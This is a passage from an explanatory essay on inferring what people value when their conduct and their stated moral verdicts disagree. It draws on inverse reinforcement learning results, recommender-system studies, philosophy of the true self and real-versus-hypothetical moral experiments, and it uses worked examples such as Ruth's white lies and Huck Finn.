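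The remaining step is to show that the sensible explanation, in the fourth row, is more complicated than the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it has to contain a lot of detail about bias. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of someone's irrationality would have to specify how much more. They also point out that people in different cultures explain the same behavior differently, and that long efforts to find a simple way to infer values from behavior have failed.

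This is the weakest step, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. An explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest available. If Ruth's behavior comes from values and weaknesses like those in the fourth row, describing them might be the most compact way to describe the behavior. A long history of failure doesn't prove much either, since physicists haven't found a complete theory and don't conclude that simplicity is a bad guide. But the argument about reversed values doesn't depend on this step, because a difference of a few characters of code is a poor reason to believe that someone loves honesty rather than hates it.

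Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the silly explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the first three, but others can divide the complexity between the two in any proportion.

Observing a person's reasoning as well as their actions could help reveal what they value, but only if the observer can interpret that reasoning. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her decision is the same either way, but her reasoning differs, so a readout of it could distinguish the two. The observer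 would first need to know which parts of her brain stood for "the cards" and which for "Bob's manner", and Armstrong and Mindermann see this as the old problem of working out what symbols mean.

People still judge each other's values and weaknesses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. They think a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, might make it possible to infer the rest.

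### "I should not have done that"

Regret seems to be an exception. Suppose Ruth lies about the scarf and says the next day, "I should not have done that." She appears to have told the observer which part of her behavior was the mistake.

In the theorem, however, a policy covers everything a person does, including talking. Explaining the sentence therefore requires a planner and a reward function, just as explaining the lie did. Ruth may value honesty and be reporting that she failed to live up to it. She may value tact, have lied for that reason, and be apologizing because people like those who apologize. She may even do the opposite of whatever she wants, in which case she wanted to tell her friend the truth and later wanted to keep her regret to herself. All three explanations predict the same words, though the last is absurd.

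An observer could ask Ruth whether she meant it. *Normative assumptions* considers this and finds that it repeats the problem, because her answer is another statement that may be insincere. Training a system on statements that people have labeled sincere or insincere has the same problem. If the speakers label their own statements, the system still relies on their word, and if others do it, the system uses one group's biases to correct another's.

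People's judgments of their own rationality are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about risk and then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds. Even the order of questions can change what people say about their values. So Ruth's regret might depend partly on whether she had just talked to a blunt friend or a gentle one.

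So the theorem still applies to regret, but regret gives the observer something specific to assume. If statements of regret are accurate, the approval term for them is zero and they reveal v directly. Ruth's ordinary conduct then reveals t and her ordinary verdicts reveal a. This assumption is more modest than assuming that everything people say is accurate, and it matches how people interpret themselves. *Normative assumptions* suggests that regret is one of the main reasons people see themselves as having particular values. It also separates regret about an outcome from regret about the decision. "I wish she'd bought a blue one" shows what Ruth would have liked, whereas "I knew it was wrong when I said it" suggests a temporary lapse.

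The assumption needs limits, though. Ruth might express regret for the lie because her friend has found out and is standing in front of her. An observer who accepts only private regret, or only lasting regret, makes a further assumption about which regrets count. *Normative assumptions* acknowledges that different people and cultures would make such choices very differently.

### Which modeling errors do harm

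No model of human behavior is exactly right, so it would help to know which mistakes are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this for methods that infer a reward function from behavior alone. They imagine a learner with unlimited data that assumes one rule for turning rewards into behavior while the person follows another. A mistake is harmless if the learner is still guaranteed to find a reward function that agrees with the true one. They consider a strict standard of agreement, where both reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and a looser one, where both only need to have the same best policies.

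If the learner assumes that people choose perfectly, no mistake about how they choose is harmless. A learner that uses the choice formula instead is guaranteed to recover the whole ranking if its only mistake is a wrong β. It is also guaranteed to recover the best policies under a wider range of mistakes, provided that the person takes each available action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that many reasonable algorithms should still work even if the person never takes some actions.

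This condition determines when Ruth's lies become a problem. If honesty is best by her own values and she is honest 60 percent of the time, the learner will find the right answer even if her lapses are thoroughly biased. If she is honest only 25 percent of the time, honesty is no longer her most common action, and the learner is no longer guaranteed to find the right answer.

A wrong β is harmless here because Skalse and Abate consider a single source, where it only scales all the rewards together and leaves their order unchanged. Ruth's case combines two sources, so a modest change in the ratio of her coefficients could reverse the conclusion about her values.

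Two other mistakes are more dangerous, one about how a person's actions affect what happens next and the other about their discount rate, which here means the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an arbitrarily small mistake of either kind can produce an error of about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 is the greatest possible distance. At 0.5, the inferred reward function is nearly unrelated to the true one. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a slightly wrong answer.

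This happens because a reward function can contain large amounts that cancel. Suppose one version of Ruth's reward function gives her an extra 900 for opening a present and takes away 1,000 one step later. If her discount factor is 0.90, the later loss counts as 900 now, so the two amounts cancel and don't affect what she does. We therefore can't tell from her behavior whether they are there. But if the factor is really 0.91, the loss counts as 910, and opening a present leaves her 10 worse off overall. That would outweigh her other rewards if they are around 1 or 2.

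Small errors in recording behavior can also matter. Someone who barely prefers honesty and someone who barely prefers lying will both tell the truth about half the time, although their values are opposed. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behavior changes smoothly with reward, including the choice formula, can guarantee a roughly correct answer when the record of behavior is slightly inaccurate.

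These are worst cases, and they allow for almost any reward function. An observer might avoid some of them by excluding reward functions with huge canceling amounts, as long as this didn't also exclude the true one. Skalse and Abate also suggest combining behavior with other kinds of data. For Ruth, that would mean using her verdicts, and the observer would again need to know how biased they are.

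### One button as an anchor

Online platforms face this problem on a large scale. They record what people click, watch and share, but a person may reply to a post out of anger or watch a video they later wish they had skipped. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) addressed the problem at Twitter by choosing one signal as an anchor for all the others.

The anchor was a "See less often" button on notifications that recommended tweets. Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They represented value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not.

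A simplified example shows how one button can help a platform interpret other actions. Suppose users value half of all notifications, never press the button on those, and press it on 1 percent of notifications overall. They must then press it on 2 percent of the notifications they don't value. Now suppose they press it on only 0.2 percent of the notifications whose tweets they share. If sharing doesn't itself affect whether they press the button, a tenth of those notifications must be unwanted and nine tenths valued, so the platform can treat sharing as evidence that a user values a notification.

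The full method makes three assumptions about the anchor. First, pressing the button carries information about value whatever else the user has done. Second, no other recorded behavior depends on whether the user presses the button, which is reasonable if pressing it is usually the last thing people do. Third, once someone has pressed it, the steps that led to it don't change what the press reveals about value.

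Milli and colleagues also had to assume an overall share of valued notifications. They chose one half, and say the choice matters little because it only rescales the results. To estimate how often users click or open notifications they value and ones they don't, they compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. They call this a rough estimate to use with care, since an algorithm trained to attract clicks may do so without offering anything of value.

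They fitted the model to three days of interactions with notifications and compared three versions. In the first, all behaviors are independent once value is known. In the second, some actions require others, since a user must open or click a notification before replying to the tweet. In the third, clicking and opening can also affect the use of the button. The table gives the probability that a user values a notification, given each action.

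| What the user does | All behaviors independent | With required steps | With clicks and opens affecting the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns notifications off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clicks the notification | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watches a video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Follows a link | 0 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replies | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Stays more than 12 seconds | 0 | 0.245 | 0.948 |

Most of the zeros in the first column were negative probabilities that Milli and colleagues had to round up. The simplified example can also produce impossible probabilities. If people press the button on 3 percent of the notifications they click, the arithmetic implies that 150 percent of those notifications are unwanted. People often click to find out what a notification is about before deciding that they don't want more like it. A model that ignores this counts clicks made out of curiosity as evidence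 of dislike.

The final version also captured subtler patterns. If someone opened a notification from their phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the probability that they valued the notification was 0.906. If they clicked it from inside the app and also stayed a long time, the probability was only 0.641, presumably because they were already there for some other reason.

These results are plausible, but they are weak evidence that the model measures value. Milli and colleagues judged each version by whether its results matched their expectations, and they added the last link after the earlier results looked wrong. They say a platform should also check, for example, whether the estimates predict users' survey answers and whether more people complain or leave when the platform relies on the estimates.

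The normative assumption is that pressing "See less often" expresses what a user values. This is more plausible than the same assumption about the "favorite" button, which people also press to save a tweet or end a conversation. But it could still be wrong. Ruth might press "See less often" on reminders to call her mother because they make her feel guilty, yet be glad on reflection that they kept coming. No amount of data about her other clicks would correct this, since the model relies on her use of the button to interpret those clicks.

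### A self that clicks and a self that chooses

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, place the conflict within the user instead. They imagine a guest who absentmindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of chips. Refilling the bowl may give the guest what they want, or it may make things worse if they were hoping the chips would go away. The host could refill a bowl of salad without much worry.

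Their model gives each user two selves. System 1 is impulsive, and moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. System 2 thinks ahead. It chooses whether to visit the platform and, when system 1 is not in control, whether to stay. After each item, there is a chance that system 2 has had enough and will get nothing more from the visit. The user may keep scrolling anyway, until an item doesn't appeal to system 1.

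Suppose each item that system 2 wants is worth 1.5, and every item takes time worth 1. System 2 wants 10 items on average. If half of all items appeal to system 1, the user scrolls through one extra item on average. The table shows how the visit changes as the platform changes its content.

| Content | Items system 2 wants | Extra items | Length of visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
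| More satisfying | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More tempting | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

Visits are equally long in the second and third rows, so a platform that looked only at length would consider the two changes equally successful, even though one made the user better off and the other made them worse off. In the last row, system 2 foresees a loss, so the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain how changes that steadily increase engagement can end with devoted users suddenly deleting their accounts.

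The platform in this model tries to make users happy but fails because it assumes that longer visits mean happier users. That assumption is correct when system 1 plays no part. Otherwise, whether it holds depends on the kind of content the platform adds.

In the model, both selves influence scrolling, but system 2 alone decides whether to visit, so returning to the platform is better evidence of system 2's preferences than staying there. Observing a return visit is like observing Ruth when she isn't tempted. Kleinberg and colleagues also show how a little more data could help a platform tell which of its content is like chips and which is like salad.

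All of this assumes, as Kleinberg and colleagues openly state, that system 2's preferences are the user's actual preferences and system 1's are an obstacle to them. Behavior might show that a person has two patterns of choice, one quick and one slow, but it can't show that only the slow one expresses what they value. Whether system 2 deserves this priority is a moral question. If system 1's pleasure counted too, some of the extra items in the table would be a benefit.

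### When the user has to do the correcting

If the platform doesn't model the conflict, users can try to teach it by ignoring content they don't want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much patience this takes. In its model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, system 1 determines for how long, and the algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will produce the most engagement.

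One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Playing the singer keeps this person listening longer, which rewards the algorithm for recommending more of those songs. Refusing to listen would train the algorithm to recommend fewer of them, but the person would give up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

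Let b be the reward from the calm music and s the smaller reward from the singer. When other listeners' habits lead the algorithm to favor the singer, refusing is worthwhile only if the listener looks more than b / (b − s) steps ahead. If the calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the threshold is 5 steps. If the singer is worth 9.5, it is 20. A listener with a shorter horizon will accept the singer every time, and the algorithm will keep recommending the singer.

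A button that takes a little effort to press can make this easier. Suppose pressing it takes 1 unit of effort and the singer holds the listener's attention twice as long as the calm music. The required horizon then falls from 5 steps to 3.5, because the listener can signal dislike of the recommendation without giving up all of the songs. The button works much like "See less often", except that the effort is part of what makes pressing it informative.

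Shirali's results assume that users know what they find rewarding and that the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves. The model leaves out the people who make the content. It also assumes, as Kleinberg and colleagues do, that system 2's reward is the one that matters. In the example, this depends heavily on the occasion, since the same person might want the singer that evening without any change in character.

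Strategic refusals also make behavior harder to interpret. Someone who turns down a song only to influence later recommendations may like it a lot. An observer who took the refusal at face value would conclude that the person placed no value on the song, when in the example they valued it at 8 out of 10.

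## Deciding whether conduct or verdict should prevail on a moral question

Suppose an observer has allowed for Ruth's habits, her temptations and her wish for approval, and her acts and opinions still disagree. The observer would put the chance that honesty matters more to her than ease at 2 percent from her conduct on eight birthdays alone, but at 95 percent from her three verdicts alone, and has to decide which to believe. What Ruth values is a separate question from whether white lies are wrong. People can value bad things, so someone who disapproves of flattery should still be able to conclude that Ruth values it.

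Some philosophers and economists would trust Ruth's verdicts, because they hold that what people stand by on reflection is more truly theirs than what moves them at the time. Others would trust her conduct, because acting takes more effort than talking and can show concerns she has never put into words. A third view is that the observer should trust either one, but only if Ruth was calm, well informed and had nothing to gain at the time. The first view means setting a high β for verdicts and a low one for conduct, the second means the reverse, and the third means a β that varies with the circumstances.

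### Verdict first

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt describes two drug addicts who both want the drug and also want to abstain. One wants the desire to abstain to win and the other doesn't care which desire wins, but both take the drug. Frankfurt holds that the first addict identifies with the desire to abstain, which makes it more truly his own, so the craving moves him against his will. An observer who had only a record of their conduct couldn't tell the two apart.

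For Frankfurt, a person's attitude to their own desires is what counts, so Ruth's general opinion of white lies isn't enough. She might think them wrong and still be glad that she can't bring herself to hurt a friend. She would then be endorsing the desire that leads her to lie, despite her verdict against lying. An observer who puts verdicts first should look for endorsements like this and give less weight to general statements.

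The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and asked why it should have any special authority. For example, Ruth might have got her wish to be more candid from a bossy aunt, while her wish to be kind might be her own.

Economists have a less philosophical reason to look beyond conduct, which is that people's actions don't always reflect their interests. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), Beshears, Choi and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, which would explain a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They list five things that tend to make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, lack of personal experience, marketing, and costs and benefits that arrive at different times. For example, an employee who stays at the savings rate an employer chose has made a passive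 choice, so the rate is poor evidence of how much the employee wants to save.

At most two of the five apply to Ruth. She says "I love it" when she doesn't think, and candor is awkward immediately but builds trust only later. The other three don't apply, because she has opened presents all her life, the choice is simple, and nobody is marketing scarves to her. Beshears and colleagues also treat people's reports of their own preferences as one imperfect guide among several, so their paper gives more reason to doubt conduct than to trust what people say.

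### Showing people their own conflicts

An experimenter can show a person where their conduct and their verdict conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this with lotteries in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They count a choice as a mistake if the person wouldn't stand by it after understanding which rule it breaks.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, first considered six rules that standard theories of rational choice assume. One is that removing an option you didn't want shouldn't change your choice among the rest. Participants either let each rule make a choice for them or chose for themselves, and this decision could affect their pay. About 85 percent accepted each rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the reverse of every rule, to check that people weren't agreeing with whatever they saw, and only 11 percent accepted those.

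Participants then made 33 choices designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. For example, someone might choose a 20 percent chance of $10 over a 40 percent chance of $6 and a 20 percent chance of $7, then switch to the $6 lottery when the $7 one was removed. Accepting a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

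Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing, and the revised decisions could also affect their pay. The table gives the results as shares of conflicts, since one person could have many. It includes an online follow-up with 500 people that tested only the independence rule, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shouldn't reverse anyone's preference between them.

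| Setting and rules | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left both alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Laboratory, reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Online, independence | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Online, independence reversed | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict sided with the standard rule about four times in five. They sided with a reversed rule only just over a third of the time, so they weren't simply deferring to rules.

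The conflicts people left unresolved are harder to interpret. Some participants may have thought the rule was right in general but wrong for that case. Others were probably tired, since changing nothing took no effort. In a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, people left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65 percent at their last.

The online results are weaker evidence for verdict first, because people treated a sensible rule and its absurd reverse almost identically. The follow-up also tested cognitive reflection with puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. People who scored below average changed their choices to fit the independence rule about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while those who scored above average did both about equally often. This makes it harder to take siding with a principle as a sign of reflection.

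Whether people regard breaking a rule as a mistake may also depend on the rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data and ran a replication with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the standard rules, but found evidence for only two of the six rules that people regard violations as mistakes. They suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of the more demanding rules even when someone points them out.

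Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design had favored the standard rules. These may look better than they should beside absurd, reversed ones, and a bare statement of a rule gives nobody a reason to break it. So they dropped the reversed rules and used lotteries where people might have a reason to break a rule. In one pair, both lotteries offer a 20 percent chance of €30, but the first offers a 42 percent chance of €9 and the second only 38 percent. Under the rule, people should choose the first. But a single draw decides both lotteries, and one time in five the first pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who dreads regret might therefore knowingly choose the second.

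Participants then reviewed all their choices relating to a rule together, including the ones that obeyed it. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and intentional if they ended up rejecting it and still breaking it. About 70 percent of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. This figure isn't directly comparable with Nielsen and Rehbeck's, because Nielsen and Rehbeck followed up only people who had initially accepted the rule. Still, the result suggests that people are much readier to defend their conduct when they can see what is attractive about it.

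The same could happen with Ruth. If she saw her principle next to a list of her six lies, she might resolve to do better. If she also saw her friend's face on each of those birthdays, she might decide that the principle was too strict. Either answer would be an endorsement, so an observer who puts endorsements first still has to decide what Ruth should see before she gives one.

### Conduct first

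People who put conduct first point out that moral talk demands little of the speaker. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025) notes that people commonly judge others by standards they don't meet themselves. Its example is a politician who condemns breaking Covid-19 rules as selfish, then breaks them when convenient.

Conduct can also show a concern that a person's principles leave out. The best-known example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, a white boy who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping slavery. Huck has learned, and believes, that helping Jim means stealing from Jim's owner. He sets out to report Jim, but when two armed men ask who is on his raft, he tells them it is a white man. Later he writes a letter telling the owner where Jim is, but after thinking about his time with Jim, he tears up the letter, expecting to go to hell.

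Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), describes Huck's dilemma over whether to report Jim as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. All of Huck's principles favor reporting Jim, and only his feelings weigh against it. Bennett thinks people should use their sympathies to check their principles, though he doesn't conclude that people should always follow their feelings.

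Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder go further in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999). They call Huck's behavior inverse akrasia, which means doing the right thing by acting against your own best judgment. They deny that judgment has a privileged place in who a person really is. In their view, an act reflects on someone to the extent that the desires and beliefs behind it are deeply held and fit the rest of that person's character.

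An observer can look for this kind of depth without having an opinion about slavery. Huck might have saved Jim once on a passing urge, but he protects Jim repeatedly, and he feels ashamed and apologizes after playing a cruel trick on him.

How hard it is for Huck to help also matters. As in the model of Ruth's temptation, his log-odds of helping are v + t, where v is +1 if he values Jim's freedom more than obeying the law and −1 if he values obedience more, and t is the combined effect of everything else that influences his choice. The table shows how much one act of help should change the belief of an observer who at first thinks both values of v equally likely.

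| What else pulls on Huck | t | Probability that he values Jim's freedom more |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment and hell, against helping | −2 | 0.85 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.73 |
| A pang of pity, toward helping | +2 | 0.57 |

An act is strong evidence of a person's values when every other influence favored acting differently, and weak evidence when something else would have produced it anyway. Huck himself would choose the last row, since he sees his pity as a weakness and thinks he failed to report Jim because he "hadn't the spunk of a rabbit". Arpaly and Schroeder would count his pity as part of v, because it is one of the things he cares about. We can't tell from his behavior which view is right.

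### What readers already know about slavery

Readers of Huckleberry Finn know that slavery is wrong, and this may be why they think Huck's pity shows his true values. Suppose a boy named Ned has grown up among abolitionists and sincerely believes that he must hide anyone escaping slavery. Two neighbors he is fond of come looking for the man hiding in his barn. Ned can't bear to deceive them, and he gives the man up. As with Huck, his feelings for the people in front of him have overcome a principle, but most readers would say that Ned had weakened, not that he had shown his true values.

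George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found a similar pattern in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). People tended to see whatever they considered morally good in someone as that person's true self. If observers do this, their judgments about Huck and Ned partly reflect their own values.

Someone defending the conduct-first rule can treat Ned like Huck and conclude that Ned cares more about his neighbors, and less about freedom, than he believes. This is consistent, and it keeps what Ned values separate from whether anyone should admire him. But Huck's story then supports the rule much less. It shows that a verdict can miss something a person cares about, but not how often this happens, or that conduct is the better guide when the observer doesn't already know which side is right.

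Even when a person's acts and verdicts agree, they can fail to reveal a sympathy that opposes both. Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who told SS officers that mass murder was a hard duty and praised them for carrying it out despite their feelings. Bennett thinks Himmler felt some sympathy too and overrode it. If so, his conduct still matched his principles, and an observer comparing the two would have found no conflict to investigate.

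### Conditions first

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls proposed testing moral principles against "considered judgments." The person judging must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, have looked carefully into the facts and feel certain of the answer. Rawls excluded judgments about hypothetical cases. He also excluded judgments reached by consciously applying a principle, since they couldn't independently test principles. Ruth's "honesty is the best policy" would fail that last condition, but her opinion of one of Daniel's lies, formed after she heard why he told it, might pass.

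In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) treat one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the worse one when the better one is available. When choices conflict, they look for evidence that some are suspect, and exclude those. Suppose someone chooses one option after hearing both described aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. An economist wouldn't know from the choices alone which to respect, but could exclude the second after learning that the room had been too dark to read in.

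Neither work weighs acts against verdicts, but an observer can apply the same idea to both by letting β depend on the circumstances:

β = b × (1/2)ᵏ

Here b is the β for an act or verdict when the person is informed, is calm and has no personal stake, and k is the number of those conditions that fail. Halving β for each failure is arbitrary, but it shows how the rule works. The table applies the rule to Ruth with b set to 2, and adds some detail about the occasions.

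| Evidence | Conditions that fail | β | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six lies at parties | Calm, no stake | 0.5 | −3 |
| One truth at a party | Calm, no stake | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| One truth by letter | No stake | 1 | +1 |
| Two verdicts at leisure | None | 2 | +4 |
| One verdict in a quarrel with Daniel | Calm, no stake | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The log-odds come to +3, so the probability that honesty matters more to Ruth is 0.95. The observer has given her letter more weight as evidence than the verdict from the quarrel.

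As before, a lower β only delays the problem when circumstances always push the same way, as parties push Ruth toward lying. With ten times as much conduct in the same proportions, the log-odds would be −10.5, and the probability that honesty matters more would be about 1 in 36,000. If the observer instead excluded everything that failed two conditions, as Bernheim and Rangel exclude suspect choices, the log-odds would be +14, and the observer would be almost certain that honesty matters more.

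The conditions can also favor different evidence. When Huck writes the letter to Jim's owner, he feels calmer than he has for days. When he tears it up, he is upset, but he is also thinking about what Jim is like, which his principles leave out. The letter is the better evidence of his values only if calm matters more than information. Having no personal stake is a doubtful requirement too, because Ruth's stake in her friend's happiness may be one of the things she values. Someone with no stake in the friendship could judge the lie impartially, but wouldn't know what it was like to care about the friend.

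### Real and imagined choices

Several experiments have measured how much a moral choice changes when its consequences are real. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 people £20 and introduced them to a stranger who was supposedly about to receive electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, participants could spend up to £1 to weaken the next shock, and the full £1 prevented it. They could keep whatever they didn't spend, with a chance of having it multiplied by up to ten. They felt a mild shock beforehand and watched the stranger's hand on video during the experiment. The stranger was actually working with the researchers, and the videos showed shocks recorded earlier.

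Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and answered as if they were in it. Their answers left them with an average of £1.53, while the people who faced the real choice kept an average of £12.52. Only 7 percent of those imagining the choice said they would keep any money, whereas everyone who faced it kept some. The written question made it sound like a choice between paying to prevent the shocks and keeping the money, which may have exaggerated the difference. In a separate survey, 74 percent of people predicted that participants would keep less money when the shocks were real.

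The gap shrank as the imagined version became more detailed. In the most detailed version, participants met the stranger, felt the sample shock and worked through all 20 rounds with imaginary money and imaginary shocks. They kept about as much as people in the real situation.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed 192 students two cages connected to a shock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. After 20 seconds, the five mice would receive a painful but nonlethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Of these students, 16 percent did not press the button. Among 83 students who only imagined the scene, 34 percent said they would not press it.

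Afterward, the students said they had been 55 percent sure, on average, that there would be no shocks, although most had felt very uncomfortable.

Before the experiment, the students in the real situation had also read ten imaginary dilemmas and judged how appropriate it would be in each to harm one person for the sake of several. These verdicts didn't predict who pressed the button, but students who had been more approving of such harm had fewer doubts and less discomfort about their choice. The verdicts therefore carried some information about the students' attitudes.

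A single choice in an experiment is weak evidence of a person's values. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, calls the evidence that hypothetical answers predict behavior "rather mixed" and notes that many studies measured each only once. In a later and larger test, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people chose whether to let two volunteers receive real, painful shocks or to shock a third volunteer instead. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted their choices.

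Participants in that study faced the same choice twice, and about a third of them switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. These people were following a principle about fairness that depended on who had already suffered, so a model that treated the two choices as independent would mistake the switch for noise. Bostyn reports other reasons in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. One participant thought that two people could bear a shock more easily because they had each other. Another wanted to leave the matter to fate and not be responsible for choosing the victim.

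### Weakness, poor prediction or a different judgment

Real choices can differ from imagined ones because people give in to temptation despite knowing what is right, predict their own behavior badly, or come to a different moral judgment when they face the real situation.

Weakness is a plausible explanation for the money experiment, since participants could gain up to £200. But people in the most detailed imagined version kept just as much, with no real money to tempt them. Although their imagined greed harmed no one, their answers suggest that the short description gave people a poor idea of the situation, and that real money wasn't the whole explanation.

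Weakness explains the mouse experiment less well. The students gained nothing either way, and the obvious temptation was to avoid actively hurting an animal. That should have made more students leave the button alone when the mice were real than in the hypothetical version, but fewer did. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge situations they have never experienced, or may give hypothetical answers partly to look virtuous.

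Both experiments compared real choices with predictions, not with moral judgments. Nobody asked participants whether keeping the money was right, and the students who imagined the mice answered the question "Would you press the button?" What people say they would do can differ from what they judge right, even when the dilemma is imaginary. In *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* (2022), the same people answered both kinds of question, and their choices favored the greater good more than their judgments did, with average scores of 3.93 and 3.41. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (2025) describes a similar gap between people's judgments about pushing someone off a footbridge to save others and what they do in a simulation.

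The choice formula can fit the mouse results without any bias. If we treat each group as one person, the log-odds of pressing the button are about 0.7 for imagined mice and 1.7 for real ones. The same difference in reward would produce both figures if β were 2.5 times as high for real choices. A difference in β can't explain the money experiment, because people who imagined the choice gave up nearly everything and people who faced it kept more than half. It couldn't explain Ruth's acts and verdicts either.

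How an observer should weigh real choices depends on why they differ from imagined ones. If people give in to temptation, the observer should discount what they do. If they are bad at predicting themselves, the observer should discount their forecasts but not necessarily their verdicts. If they judge differently in the real situation because they understand it better, the observer should trust their conduct more. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask people beforehand both what is right and what they would do, then ask afterward whether they had done the right thing. Even then, someone who defends doing what they had earlier called wrong might have learned something or might be making excuses.

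### Ruth, Huck and a generous donor

Applying the rules to the same people shows most clearly how they disagree. Ruth does less than her verdicts require, and Huck acts against his. Samuel earns £40,000 a year and gives away £4,000, though he says that nobody has to give more than 1 percent.

| Person | Verdict first | Conduct first | Conditions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Honesty matters more | Ease matters more | Honesty, if calm matters more than being with her friend |
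| Huck | The owner's claim matters more | Jim's freedom matters more | Jim's freedom, if information matters more than calm |
| Samuel | Giving less than £400 is wrong; more is left open | Giving £4,000 matters to him | Giving £4,000 matters to him, if he decided calmly |

Samuel's case looks like a conflict only if the observer misreads his verdict. "Nobody has to give more than 1 percent" sets a minimum, and doesn't mean that £400 is the best amount to give. An assistant that confused the two would cut his donations by nine tenths out of respect for his principles. If Samuel is also glad that he gives £4,000, his endorsement agrees with his conduct, and all three rules can give the same answer. (Some philosophers would say that his verdict concerns what people owe and his giving concerns how he wants to live, so the two were never about the same thing.)

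Many people would say that Ruth values honesty and that Huck values Jim, but verdict first gives only the answer about Ruth, and conduct first gives only the answer about Huck. People who accept both answers may be relying on their own views about honesty and slavery.

One of the conditions could justify both answers without a moral premise of that kind. Suppose the observer discounts any act or verdict that the person stood to gain from. Ruth's lies gave her a pleasant evening. Huck put himself in danger to protect Jim and believed he would go to hell for it, while condemning runaways would have pleased the people who raised him. The condition also gives the answer most readers would want about Ned, since he kept his neighbors' goodwill by giving up the man in his barn. Samuel's £4,000 counts as strong evidence because he has to pay it.

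This works only if relief from a painful feeling doesn't count as a gain for Huck. Protecting Jim spared Huck the misery of betraying him, just as lying spared Ruth the sight of her friend's disappointment. An observer who discounts Ruth's lies for that reason but not Huck's has already decided that pity for Jim is one of Huck's values and that dread of an awkward moment isn't one of Ruth's. And if Ruth lies because she can't bear to see her friend hurt, she too acts out of pity.

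## Whether there is one objective to infer

Every rule for weighing Ruth's acts against her verdicts assumes that both are evidence of the same thing. If she places a single value on honesty, her lies and her disapproval of lying can't both reflect it accurately, and the observer has to decide which to trust. But her verdicts might reflect what she thinks is right, while her acts reflect what she wants on the whole. Both could then be accurate, and discounting either would lose good evidence.

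### Interpreting words and deeds together

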